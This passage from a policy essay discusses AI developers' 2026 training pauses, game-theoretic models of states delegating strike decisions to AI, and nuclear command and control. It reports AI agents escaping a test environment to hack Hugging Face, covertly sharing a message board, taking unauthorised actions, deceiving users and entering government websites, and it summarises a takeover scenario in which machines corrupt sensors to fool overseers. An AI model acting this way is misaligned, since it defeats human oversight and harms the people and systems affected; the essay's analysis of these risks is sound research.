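Part of the reason was an accident in which AI agents that OpenAI had created broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. According to the reporter Deepa Seetharaman, OpenAI then paused much of its model development for two weeks. In its statement *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI also cited early evidence that its then-unreleased model Astra might reach the level of hacking skill it classes as critical. Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that OpenAI had disclosed this possibility on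 7 August. OpenAI released the model less than four weeks after that disclosure.

OpenAI took longer to notice a problem with its models than to act on it. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *The Pacing of the Frontier*, the company had trained models for months while they had access to what amounted to a shared message board, and it discovered this only after the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's employees knew the systems well and had good reason to watch them, so an army's general staff or an electricity company would probably find such behaviour harder to detect.

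Anthropic at first insisted that its safeguards were good enough that it didn't need to slow down. By 1 September it had paused some training too, after its model Claude took unauthorised actions during tests. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that about 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work, and that each team had to meet set criteria before returning to its old job. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that these changes were a good first step but the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

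On 28 September, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what its users asked without checking with them. A week earlier, OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that some of its agents had entered government websites without authorisation (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

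OpenAI made a real sacrifice by shelving GPT-6.1, which it had expected to be much better at working without human help. But it already had a substitute on sale, GPT-6 Astra, which had come out that same month. On 17 November, seven weeks after shelving GPT-6.1, OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), its safety report on the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. As with the 737 MAX, the product line returned after its maker had worked on the fault. But OpenAI, unlike Boeing, acted before the product reached customers, and nobody had died.

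Anthropic announced its longest delay on 30 November. It had put off pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and protect it from theft. Its chief executive, Amodei (2026), said in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that no incident had prompted the delay. He wanted the industry to go more slowly but called a complete pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from building more capable models to projects such as alignment, according to Rojas (2026) in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*.

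Amodei considers a six-week delay substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) reports an estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, whose model of AI progress suggests that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. He thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is small because only one training run is delayed. Anthropic's researchers keep running experiments and improving their methods in the meantime, so much of the progress needed for the next model still happens on time.

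Anthropic's other promise, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones, would do more if the company kept it. Lifland estimates that it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's forecasting model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, by 37 days. These delays are modest because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

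These estimates depend on uncertain assumptions about how AI speeds up its own development. They also measure only time, whereas Amodei wanted better security and alignment. If Anthropic's engineers used the six weeks to close a gap through which someone could have stolen the model, the delay would be worth far more than three days. Outsiders cannot easily check what Anthropic did with the six weeks. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic might have finished one round of pretraining and been due to move on to later stages anyway. Another replied that someone inside the company would expose such a deception. Anthropic has begun to give independent evaluators access similar to its staff's, which might make such questions easier to settle.

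In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Dave Karpf objected to leaving these decisions to the companies at all, and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race when Amodei first proposed to slow it. Being ahead makes it easier for a company to be careful. Investors did not seem to mind the delay. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, though one day's trading cannot show why.

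The year's events support the first premise better than a sceptic might have expected in 2023. Developers looked for dangerous behaviour, found some in tests of particular models, and gave up revenue or time as a result. A real break-in had warned them, but they did not wait for a disaster. However, each pause lasted weeks, and both companies meant to continue.

The implications for weapons are less clear. OpenAI and Anthropic were deciding when to train or release their own models, not what a defence ministry might connect them to. Developers also had records of what their agents did and could repeat a test to find out why. After a drone strikes the wrong vehicle in a war, the wreckage may lie behind enemy lines, and investigators may be unable to tell a software fault from a bad order or a deliberate deception. Waiting until January is also a different commitment from keeping AI away from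 weapons, which would mean refusing to use it for decades, including during wars.

### When restraint has lasted

Fear of a technology prompts restraint more reliably than it sustains it. The ban on blinding laser weapons has lasted partly because countries gave up little by accepting it. Where restraint has required greater sacrifice, it has needed support from something besides fear of the technology. In aviation, the law provided that support, since no airline could fly a grounded aircraft unnoticed. In the Second World War, the expectation of retaliation discouraged the use of gas, and it has also played a large part in nuclear restraint. Syria's government, which faced neither effective enforcement nor retaliation in kind, resumed using gas.

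Clear rules are easier to apply. An observer can usually tell whether a soldier or a victim detonated a charge. A rule that requires "appropriate" human judgment is harder to apply, because an officer can break it while sincerely believing that she has not. Diplomats negotiating over autonomous weapons face this problem too. Narrow limits may also last longer than broad ones. The ban on blinding lasers still allowed useful lasers, and regulators accepted the MCAS flight-control software once Boeing had limited its authority over the plane.

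Restraint also lasts better when people settle its terms before they are under pressure. Stock exchanges, for example, decide in advance how far prices must fall before trading stops. Similarly, Anthropic's reassigned teams had to meet set criteria, so managers could not simply declare the problem solved when they wanted their engineers back. Amodei says the delay to pretraining will continue if safety work has not progressed enough by January, but the company itself will judge whether it has.

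Early action matters most when armies are likely to come to depend on a weapon. In 1995, no army had built its tactics around blinding lasers, so no officers' careers or factory orders depended on them. With AI in weapons, the chance to act that early has partly passed, and the other conditions look hard to meet. When an enemy jams radio links, a drone that needs a human operator is a poor substitute for one that can finish its attack alone. Cheating would be hard to detect because an army could let a drone attack without human approval by changing a software setting, and an inspector would see no difference in the aircraft.

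## How rivalry changes the choice

Suppose two hostile states each require an officer to approve every drone strike. Both know that if software chose the targets, their drones would react faster and could keep attacking when the enemy jams their radios, but might also attack the wrong people. Whether either state drops the requirement depends partly on what it expects the other to do. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on other people's choices, can show when this rivalry would push both states to let software choose targets.

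### The delegation game

Each state can keep human approval of strikes or delegate the decision to AI. If both keep it, each scores 0. A state that delegates alone gains a military advantage, *g*, but loses *a* from accidents such as mistaken attacks, hacked weapons and unintended escalation, so it scores *g* − *a*. Its rival, which still waits for officers to approve each strike, loses *l*. If both delegate, their advantages cancel out and each loses *A* from accidents. This loss is probably at least as large as *a*, because two automated forces can also react to each other's mistakes.

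Each state can find its best choice by considering the rival's two options in turn. If the rival keeps human approval, delegating is better when *g* is larger than *a*. If the rival delegates, delegating is better when *A* is smaller than *l*. Each comparison can go either way, so there are four possible games. The table shows them for *g* = 4 and *l* = 6.

| Accident costs | Delegating alone | Keeping approval while the rival delegates | Both delegating | Stable result |
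|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* = 1, *A* = 3 | 3 | −6 | −3 | Both delegate (prisoner's dilemma) |
| *a* = 5, *A* = 5 | −1 | −6 | −5 | Both keep approval, or both delegate (assurance game) |
| *a* = 1, *A* = 9 | 3 | −6 | −9 | Exactly one delegates (chicken) |
| *a* = 5, *A* = 9 | −1 | −6 | −9 | Both keep approval |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the harm from accidents is small compared with what a state can gain or lose. Delegating to AI scores a state 3 instead of 0 if its rival holds back, and −3 instead of −6 if the rival delegates too. Both states therefore delegate and score −3, though each would score 0 if both held back. Knowing about the danger of accidents doesn't change their choice, because the scores already include it.

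In the assurance game, each state prefers to keep human approval unless its rival delegates, so its choice depends on how much it trusts its rival not to. If a state thinks its rival will delegate with probability *p*, keeping approval scores −6*p* on average, and delegating scores −1 × (1 − *p*) − 5*p*, or −1 − 4*p*. Keeping approval is better as long as *p* is below one half. If *l* were 10 instead of 6, the limit would fall to one sixth, so a state that expects to suffer badly from being left behind may delegate even if it only weakly suspects that its rival will.

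Chicken is named after drivers who speed towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve. In this game, the outcome is manageable if one state automates its forces but disastrous if both do. If its rival has already delegated, a state does better to accept the disadvantage (−6) than to delegate too (−9). Each state therefore wants to delegate first and make sure the other knows it. If neither can, the only equilibrium in which both use the same strategy has each delegating with probability one half. Both then delegate a quarter of the time, and each gets −9.

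When *a* is greater than *g* and *A* is greater than *l*, each state does better by keeping human approval whatever its rival does, so neither needs a treaty or even trust in the other to keep it.

The same states can move from one game to another. Suppose they start where restraint is the better choice, with *a* = 5 and *A* = 9, and then go to war. Jamming makes drones that need an operator much less useful, so *g* rises from 4 to 7. Defeat now threatens a state's survival, so *l* rises from 6 to 12. Delegating alone now scores 2. If the rival delegates, delegating too scores −9, while holding back scores −12. The states are now in a prisoner's dilemma, even though the machines are as dangerous as before.

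Better technology can have the same effect by lowering *a* and *A*. Leaders act on the accident costs they believe in, so recognising a danger raises *a* and *A* only for those who recognise it. If an AI system behaved well in tests but had harmful goals of its own, its accident costs would look low, and rivals would have strong reason to adopt it.

### How governments and researchers describe the choice

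Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, said in February 2026 that governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma" because they wanted responsible limits on military AI but did not want to restrict themselves more than their adversaries. He was speaking at a summit in A Coruña, Spain, where 35 of the 85 countries attending signed non-binding principles, including human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, counted 40 signatories later that month, compared with more than 60 for the previous summit's document in 2024. The 2026 document was also the first from these summits that neither the United States nor China endorsed. Delegates told reporters that tension between the United States and its European allies had also made some countries reluctant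 to sign joint agreements.

A month earlier, the US Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, told commanders in its AI strategy that moving too slowly was riskier than "imperfect alignment". In the delegation game, this amounts to believing that *l* is larger than *A*. Under the strategy, new commercial models should reach the armed forces within 30 days of their public release, and a board that meets monthly can waive requirements not fixed by law. One project would use AI agents for "battle management and decision support", from planning a campaign to carrying out attacks. Several others concern simulation, intelligence or office work, and nothing in the strategy requires people to stop approving strikes.

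Researchers have modelled this choice in different ways. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, presents it as a prisoner's dilemma in which the defence minister of a mid-sized state must accept verifiable limits on autonomous weapons or rush the weapons into service. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) measures a state's security as its own AI capability minus its rival's, with the rival's weighted by the intensity of the rivalry. If safety work slows a state down, pausing for safety while its rival continues always makes it less secure. But the formula leaves out the cost of accidents, so this conclusion follows from how it defines security. The paper's justification is that defeat by a rival is an immediate risk, while losing control of AI is a later one.

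In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue instead that building superintelligence is so dangerous that each state would prefer mutual restraint even to winning the race, which makes it an assurance game. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, also argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium.

These views are compatible because they concern different technologies. A state that expects superintelligence to kill everyone has nothing to gain by building it first. A state deciding whether to let its drones pick out tanks by themselves would suffer less harm from an accident and may have an urgent military need, so a prisoner's dilemma is more plausible. Rivalry therefore gives states a stronger reason to take many smaller steps than to take one obviously catastrophic step.

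### More than two states

As more states become able to give AI a dangerous power, it becomes less likely that all of them will refrain. Suppose nine states could do so and each refrains with probability 0.99. If their decisions are independent, all nine refrain with probability 0.99^9, or about 0.91. If each refrains with probability 0.95, the figure falls to about 0.63.

Like the restraint argument's five premises, though, these decisions aren't independent. One terrible accident could frighten every government, and a new weapon from one exporter could tempt several. If the nine decisions always matched, the probability that all nine states refrain would be 0.95, much better than the 0.63 for independent decisions. But all nine would delegate in the other 5% of cases, compared with about two in a trillion if the decisions were independent.

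States also react to one another. The figure of 0.95 might apply to each state only while the others hold back. In that case, 0.63 is the probability that no state starts delegating. In the other 37% of cases, the remaining states face a rival that has delegated, and those for which *A* is below *l* have a reason to follow. They might not all follow, and a small state with fifty autonomous drones has not given AI the means to destroy humanity. The restraint argument can still hold if some states delegate, provided the others contain them instead of copying them.

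### Racing to the precipice

The best-known model of an AI race, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), is about the people who build AI. In it, *n* teams compete to create the first very powerful system. Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, where *e* measures the enmity between teams. At *e* = 1, a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster.

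Suppose none of the *n* teams knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety level *s* by a tiny amount, *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e*, so the expected gain is *εse*/*μ*. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case the cut has made its own AI more dangerous, an expected loss of *ε*/*n*. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, which gives *s* = *μ*/(*en*), or 1 if that figure is above 1.

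With *μ* = 1, two teams that are bitter enemies (*e* = 1) each choose a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five such teams, it is 80%. If two teams have an enmity of only 0.5, both choose complete safety and the chance of disaster is zero, so rivalry doesn't always lead teams to cut corners in this model. A high *μ* also makes the race safer, because skill then matters more than cutting corners.

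Armstrong and colleagues also found that knowing more about capabilities can make the race more dangerous. If each of the two bitter enemies knows its own capability, or both teams' capabilities, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to about 67%. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks to compensate, and so does a leader that can see a close competitor.

The model does not cover an army deciding whether to keep human approval, but its reasoning about margins still applies. A state may give up a little human checking for a slightly better chance of winning, even if it fears the result. The model has a single race with a single winner, and nobody learns from small accidents on the way, whereas an army that delegates badly may lose soldiers to its own drones within a week and can reverse its decision. The model also treats the teams' choices as a settled equilibrium, though Armstrong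 and colleagues suggest that teams could make agreements to escape it.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that players who fell behind were driven to unsafe choices, a result that also bears on armies. In each round, the unsafe choice earned more points whatever the other player did. Two players who always chose safety could expect 59 points each, while two who never did could expect 68, before accounting for the risk of losing everything. Both players therefore did better by never choosing safety as long as that risk was below 9/68, or about 13%. A game played for points cannot show how generals behave, but the finding fits the logic of the delegation game, because a state that is losing has more to gain from a risky change. A weak nuclear power might automate retaliation to make its threats more believable.

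### Handing over control step by step

Some researchers expect rivalry to put AI in charge through a long series of reasonable decisions, without anyone choosing that outcome. In a 2021 story by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, machine-learning systems run factories, design drones and help the Pentagon decide what to buy. People can no longer judge the designs, so they judge the results, such as whether American cities stay safe in elaborate war games. In one game, the drones let the enemy take a city but corrupt the city's communications so that everything looks fine. People respond by adding satellites and other sensors, and they keep fixing such failures for years.

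Many people in the story are frightened, and for a time they could still shut the machines down. But a country that did so alone would become militarily irrelevant, and its own AI systems can produce good forecasts showing this. Governments do adopt safety rules and treaties, provided that these don't make them much less competitive. Eventually the machines take over the sensors that would have revealed a problem, and kill or disempower anyone who tries to intervene. Christiano, who was illustrating one way things could fail, wrote that society handles AI more competently in the story than he expected, but that the technical problem is also harder than he expected. The story challenges the restraint argument because people recognise the danger and still fail to prevent the disaster.

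*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) argues that competition could have similar results through a kind of evolution. AI systems differ, developers copy the successful ones, and some spread faster than others. At first, people carefully check what a system does. After months without an error, they drop the checks to save time, then give the system vaguer goals and more resources, such as bank accounts and control over other AIs. Companies and countries that refuse to do this lose ground to those that do. The systems that spread may also be less scrupulous, because an AI whose rule is "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one that must never break it.

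Selection of this kind is probably weaker among armies than among companies. A badly run company can go bankrupt in a year, but states rarely disappear, and most armies go decades without a major war to test their methods. Selection can also favour caution, since other armies will not want to copy one whose weapons attack its own side. But if one army wins a battle with autonomous weapons, others can copy it within months without losing a war themselves.

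The third account applies even if the AI is neither deceptive nor power-seeking. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) starts from the fact that states need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the armed forces, so even a dictator cannot mistreat everyone. If AI does this work, governments have less reason to care what people want. A state that keeps people in these roles may fall behind one that automates, so rivalry pushes both to automate. Kulveit and colleagues think people might fail to notice this and coordinate to stop it, because the pressures reinforce one another. For example, companies that grow rich by replacing workers can spend the money on lobbying against limits on automation.

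In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that such accounts include only the feedback that makes things worse. In these accounts, societies slide towards catastrophe without serious opposition, whereas real technologies have provoked strikes, political movements and conflict. He cites the historian Alex Roland, who wrote that military technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it.

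Jedlička is right that a forecast should include resistance, but he does not show that the resistance would win, and one of the mechanisms he lists, lock-in, makes earlier choices hard to reverse. Roland's image of a door also leaves out rivals. A state may be free not to go through the door, but that choice looks different once an enemy has gone through it.

### Reasons for rivals to hold back

Delegation can be a military handicap. An autonomous drone helps the enemy if it mistakes its own side's trucks for enemy ones, and a skilled enemy will try to cause such mistakes. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) warns that adversaries can do damage without firing a shot by corrupting an army's data or manipulating its models. These risks raise *a*, the harm from accidents, and a competent general has a selfish reason to avoid a weapon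 when *a* is high.

This is a good reason to doubt that armies will delegate everything as soon as they can. But it protects people mainly from bad software, and engineers are working to improve the software. Annett and Giordano also observe that competition can make institutions less patient with careful evaluation. An army in a hurry may adopt a weapon without finding out how much harm its accidents could do.

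Commanders also want forces that obey. Suppose a government agrees to a ceasefire while a hundred of its drones are hunting tanks beyond radio contact. If the drones attack an hour later, they may restart the war. Leaders who want to threaten, bargain and stop at the right moment need weapons that respond to orders, so even those who care nothing for ethics have a reason to keep humans in control.

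But a ruler who wants obedience may also prefer machines. Kulveit and colleagues point out that AI systems, if people can control them, don't build their own power bases or challenge authority out of personal conviction. A ruler who fears a coup may therefore trust drones more than generals. Whether he delegates to machines depends on whether he worries more about them disobeying or about his officers disobeying.

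People can also exaggerate a race. In the late 1950s, American politicians warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour, but satellite photographs later helped to show that the United States was ahead. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, has called the idea of an AI race between the United States and China "the most dangerous fiction". Officials who want money or fewer rules have a reason to say a rival is close behind.

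A false belief about a race can still start one. Jedlička cites sociologist Robert Merton's example of a sound bank that fails because its customers expect it to fail and withdraw their money. In the assurance game, a state that wrongly believes its rival is about to delegate may delegate in response, giving the rival a real reason to follow. Such a race could do harm before the weapons were finished. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that it would worsen existing tensions and make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war.

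### Demonstrating restraint

A state that intends to hold back can try to prove it. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. The paper is about a state that dominates its rivals, not about human approval of drone strikes, but some of its methods could work for both.

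A government can "tie its hands" by ensuring that it would suffer for breaking a promise. It could pass a law that requires human approval for every strike, so that breaking it would cause a scandal at home and damage the government's reputation abroad. A stronger method is to remove the option of breaking the promise, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. For example, a state might build drones whose warheads cannot arm without a coded message from an operator.

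Both methods become less reliable as the stakes change. A law that stops a government from delegating for a small advantage may not stop it when delegating would win a war. Patell and Guest call this the "power shift" problem. They also describe a "type shift" problem, in which the people in charge change, or change their minds. The American rules on autonomous weapons, for example, are already due for an update under a later administration. Voters may not hold a leader to a promise made to an enemy, since they have little reason to punish a breach that benefits their own country.

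Even imperfect reassurance can work, however. In the assurance game with *l* = 6, a state holds back if it thinks its rival is less than 50% likely to delegate. A public law, a history of keeping promises and some drones that visibly need an operator might lower that estimate from 60% to 40%.

### Verification and software

In a prisoner's dilemma, reassurance doesn't work, because a state does better by delegating even if it trusts its rival completely. Verification, meaning independent checks that each side is keeping an agreement, can change the incentives. Suppose that inspectors catch secret delegation with probability *d* before it brings any advantage, and that the other state then delegates too. A state that cheats gets *g* − *a* if inspectors miss it and −*A* if they catch it. With *g* = 4, *a* = 1 and *A* = 3, it gets 3 × (1 − *d*) − 3*d* on average, or 3 − 6*d*. Keeping the agreement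 gives 0, so cheating is worse when *d* is above one half.

Inspectors who catch slightly more than half of all cheating would therefore turn the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. If a crisis raised *g* from 4 to 10, they would have to catch more than three quarters of it. They would also have to catch it quickly, because cheating discovered only after the war would not be deterred.

Nuclear weapons inspectors have had something physical to measure. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) give an example in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*. A 1987 treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside but carried a different warhead, so inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons. Fujimoto and Benz argue that AI has no equivalent. Researchers who study the inner workings of AI models cannot yet produce evidence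 about a system's behaviour that all experts would accept.

A drone's software determines whether it needs approval, so an army could replace the code the day after an inspector reads it. Even if the warhead needs a coded message, an army could break the agreement by having a computer at headquarters send it. Armies could keep sealed records of who approved each strike, but a record that somebody pressed a button is evidence only of formal control, not of effective control.

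Armies also have a good reason to keep inspectors away from their code, which would show an enemy how to jam or deceive the weapon. An inspection that reveals enough to prove compliance may also reveal enough to make the inspected state less safe. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman described this problem in "Why Arms Control Is So Rare", which *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) cites in its work on verifying AI restraint. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, knowledge of capabilities made the race more dangerous, which is another reason to limit what inspectors pass on. The model did not test knowledge of precautions, so it is not evidence against checking whether people approve strikes.

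Fujimoto and Benz suggest it may be too early for formal limits and point to confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation. Two armies might tell each other which weapons can attack without human approval, or set up a telephone line for reporting a malfunction before the other side retaliates. Such measures can keep two states from delegating control to AI out of fear of each other when both would prefer to hold back. They help much less when each state would delegate even if it knew the other would not.

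## Nuclear weapons

As far as outsiders know, no government lets a machine launch a nuclear weapon by itself. If people refuse to give machines control of anything, it will probably be nuclear weapons. Leaders have had more than eighty years to learn what these weapons do, only nine states have them, and one mistaken launch could kill millions of people within an hour. Nobody can call back a ballistic missile, whereas an army that delegates too much to its drones can change their settings later.

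Governments have delegated parts of the decision to use nuclear weapons before. During the Cold War, American presidents gave commanders advance permission to use them, and the Soviet Union built a system to pass the launch decision to officers in a bunker if its leaders were dead. Both countries also relied on computers to detect an attack.

### From warning to launch

Nuclear command and control consists of the sensors, communications, people and procedures a state uses to detect an attack, decide whether to use nuclear weapons and send the order. The American system is the best documented. The table shows how it might respond to land-based missiles from Russia, which would take about half an hour to arrive. The times are rough estimates by former officers and outside analysts.

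| Stage | What happens | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Satellites pick up the heat of the rocket engines | About 1 minute |
| Assessment | Officers in Colorado judge whether the signal is real | About 3 minutes, though radars may not confirm it for another 10 |
| Decision | The president joins a call with advisers and commanders, hears the options and chooses | 6 to 10 minutes |
| Order | The president proves his identity with a code, and the Pentagon sends a short coded message | 1 to 2 minutes |
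| Launch | Crews check the message and fire | About 2 minutes for land-based missiles, 15 for submarines |

A missile from a submarine near the American coast could arrive in 10 to 15 minutes, which would leave the president almost no time to decide how to respond. Ronald Reagan complained in his memoirs that he would have had six minutes to respond to a blip on a radar screen.

The president has complete formal control over a nuclear launch because he can order one without anyone's consent, but his effective control is much weaker. He has only minutes to decide, and his only information comes from sensors and officers.

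The president has to decide that fast only if he wants to fire land-based missiles before incoming warheads destroy them. An enemy can't easily find submarines at sea, so a president who doubts the warning can wait to see whether anything explodes and still retaliate. A state with few missiles and no submarines on patrol has less freedom to wait.

### Advance orders and the dead hand

Declassified documents show that in the late 1950s President Eisenhower authorised certain commanders to use nuclear weapons if an attack killed him or left no time to reach him. His successors kept versions of these instructions. Under one version, if the president was dead or missing after an attack, commanders were to strike both the Soviet Union and China, even if only one was responsible. President Johnson changed this in October 1968. British prime ministers still write letters to the commanders of the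 country's missile submarines, who are to open them only if an attack has destroyed the government.

These leaders delegated to people, who could notice that something was wrong and hesitate. But they still gave up personal control of the gravest decision they might face, because they feared that an enemy could otherwise prevent retaliation by killing them.

The Soviet Union had the same fear and gave machines a larger role. Its Perimeter system, operational from 1985, is the best-known example of a dead hand, a system built to ensure nuclear retaliation after a country's leaders are killed, with part or all of the process automated. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, describe its central steps, and former Soviet officers have described how it began and ended:

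1. The leadership activated the system in a crisis. It was not meant to run at full readiness in peacetime.
2. A network of sensors looked for the radiation, ground tremors and air pressure of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory.
3. If the sensors found one, the system checked whether it still had a communications link to the leadership.
4. If the link was dead, the system assumed that the leaders were dead too, and transferred launch authority to a small crew in a protected bunker.
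5. The crew decided whether to launch. If they did, special rockets would fly across the country and radio the order to the missiles that had survived.

Soviet planners had considered a fully automatic version and rejected it. They kept a person in the loop even though they were preparing for the destruction of their own government, which is good evidence for the restraint argument. But that person's control might have been mostly formal. An officer underground, with dead telephone lines and sensors indicating nuclear explosions, would have had few ways to check what had happened and strong reason to believe that his country had been destroyed.

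Perimeter may also have made a mistaken war less likely. A leader who trusted it could wait when a warning was uncertain, knowing that his forces would retaliate even if he died. But the Soviet Union kept it secret, so it couldn't deter an attack. A Russian general said in 2011 that Perimeter still existed, and Schwartz and Horowitz think it may be active in some form today.

### Petrov's false alarm

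On the night of 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet early-warning centre near Moscow when a satellite reported an American missile launch. Soon his screen showed five missiles. According to the World Economic Forum (2018), Petrov held a telephone to the duty officer in one hand and an intercom to the computer room in the other while sirens wailed. His technicians could not find the missiles on radar or through telescopes, and he couldn't see why the United States would start a nuclear war with only five. He told the duty officer that it was a false alarm. Investigators later concluded that the satellite had mistaken sunlight on high clouds for rocket exhaust.

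Petrov had no authority to launch anything, and his superiors might have found the error themselves. Schwartz and Horowitz claim only that Soviet leaders could have ordered immediate retaliation if he had passed on the warning as real.

Petrov had effective control over his part of the process because he had a second source of information, a few minutes to think, and enough knowledge of the system to doubt it. His reasoning could have been wrong, since an enemy might have used five missiles to kill the Soviet leadership before a larger attack. A programmer could also have instructed the software to disregard very small attacks. But Petrov could respond to a problem that nobody had expected, while a programmer would have had to foresee it to write the instruction.

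American officers had caught similar errors. In November 1979, their screens showed a large Soviet attack because someone had loaded a training exercise into the live system. In June 1980, a faulty computer chip produced false reports of missiles. Both times, officers checked the sensors directly and found no attack. So people can catch convincing false alarms from computers, but they need some way to check the computers' output.

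### The case that no leader will delegate launch

*AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (Singer, 2026) applies the restraint argument to nuclear weapons in detail. Peter W. Singer, an American expert on military technology, argues that no government is likely to delegate a nuclear launch to a machine, now or later.

His main reason is that leaders want power. Politicians wouldn't let an AI choose a Supreme Court judge, so they are very unlikely to let one decide whether to start a nuclear war, and they are confident in their own judgement. In a democracy, a leader who proposed it would face a public outcry and probably lose office. Dictators are even less willing to share important decisions. In China, as Singer points out, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also leads the Communist Party, can authorise a launch.

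Armed forces also have little need for AI in choosing nuclear targets. AI helps most in finding small, moving targets and striking them repeatedly. In the first four weeks of the 2026 war with Iran, American forces hit more than 10,000 targets, and both sides used AI. Nuclear weapons are for large targets, which Singer considers easier to find than conventional ones, and planners have mostly chosen them in advance.

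AI is also poorly suited to controlling nuclear weapons. An enemy would try to deceive the system with false data, and engineers have found it very hard to make AI systems robust against such tricks. Developers also can't train a system on records of nuclear wars between two nuclear-armed states, because there haven't been any.

Singer also cites a study of more than 9,000 requests for AI-related proposals published by the Chinese armed forces. None concerned using AI for nuclear decisions. This is useful evidence because the requests show what the armed forces want to buy, whereas diplomats may say only what sounds responsible. But a government would probably not publish requests for its most secret nuclear projects, so the study can't rule them out.

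The argument from self-interest works best for a leader who is alive and in contact with his forces. A dead hand takes no decisions from him and adds to his power, because it carries out his wishes after he is dead. The Soviet leaders who approved Perimeter did so even though they trusted their own judgement. A dictator who suspects that his officers would refuse to launch might even prefer a machine, for the same reason that a ruler who fears a coup might prefer drones to generals.

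Technical objections may also weaken with time. If engineers make AI much harder to deceive, a government will have one less reason to deny it control of nuclear weapons. Singer accepts that technology and laws may change and relies mostly on politics, so his case depends heavily on how leaders think about their own deaths.

### What governments have promised

Several governments have said publicly that humans will control nuclear weapons. Their promises differ in what they cover and how firmly they bind anyone.

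| Commitment | What it covers | Force |
|---|---|---|
| American, British and French statement, 2022 | Human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and carrying out nuclear decisions | Political promise |
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Political statement without verification |
| Section 1638 of the US defence act for fiscal 2025 | Human action in carrying out the president's nuclear decisions | Statement of national policy, which Congress can change |
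| UN General Assembly resolution 80/23, December 2025 | Nuclear command, control and communications systems | Not legally binding |
| Trump and Xi, November 2026 | "Major" military operations | An understanding that an American official described on television |

President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" after a 90-minute meeting in Lima (Lonergan, 2026, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*). According to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes*, the two countries had never agreed on this before, and China had resisted a public declaration. A month earlier, a US national security memorandum had forbidden using AI to get around the existing procedures for a nuclear launch.

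Singer thinks the leaders found this easy to agree on because neither would have considered delegating anyway. If he is right, the statement did little to change their plans, but it could still reassure each side about the other. That would help in an assurance game, where states hold back as long as they expect their rivals to.

Russia hasn't made such a pledge, according to Schwartz and Horowitz. This is a serious gap because Russia inherited Perimeter and has one of the two largest nuclear arsenals.

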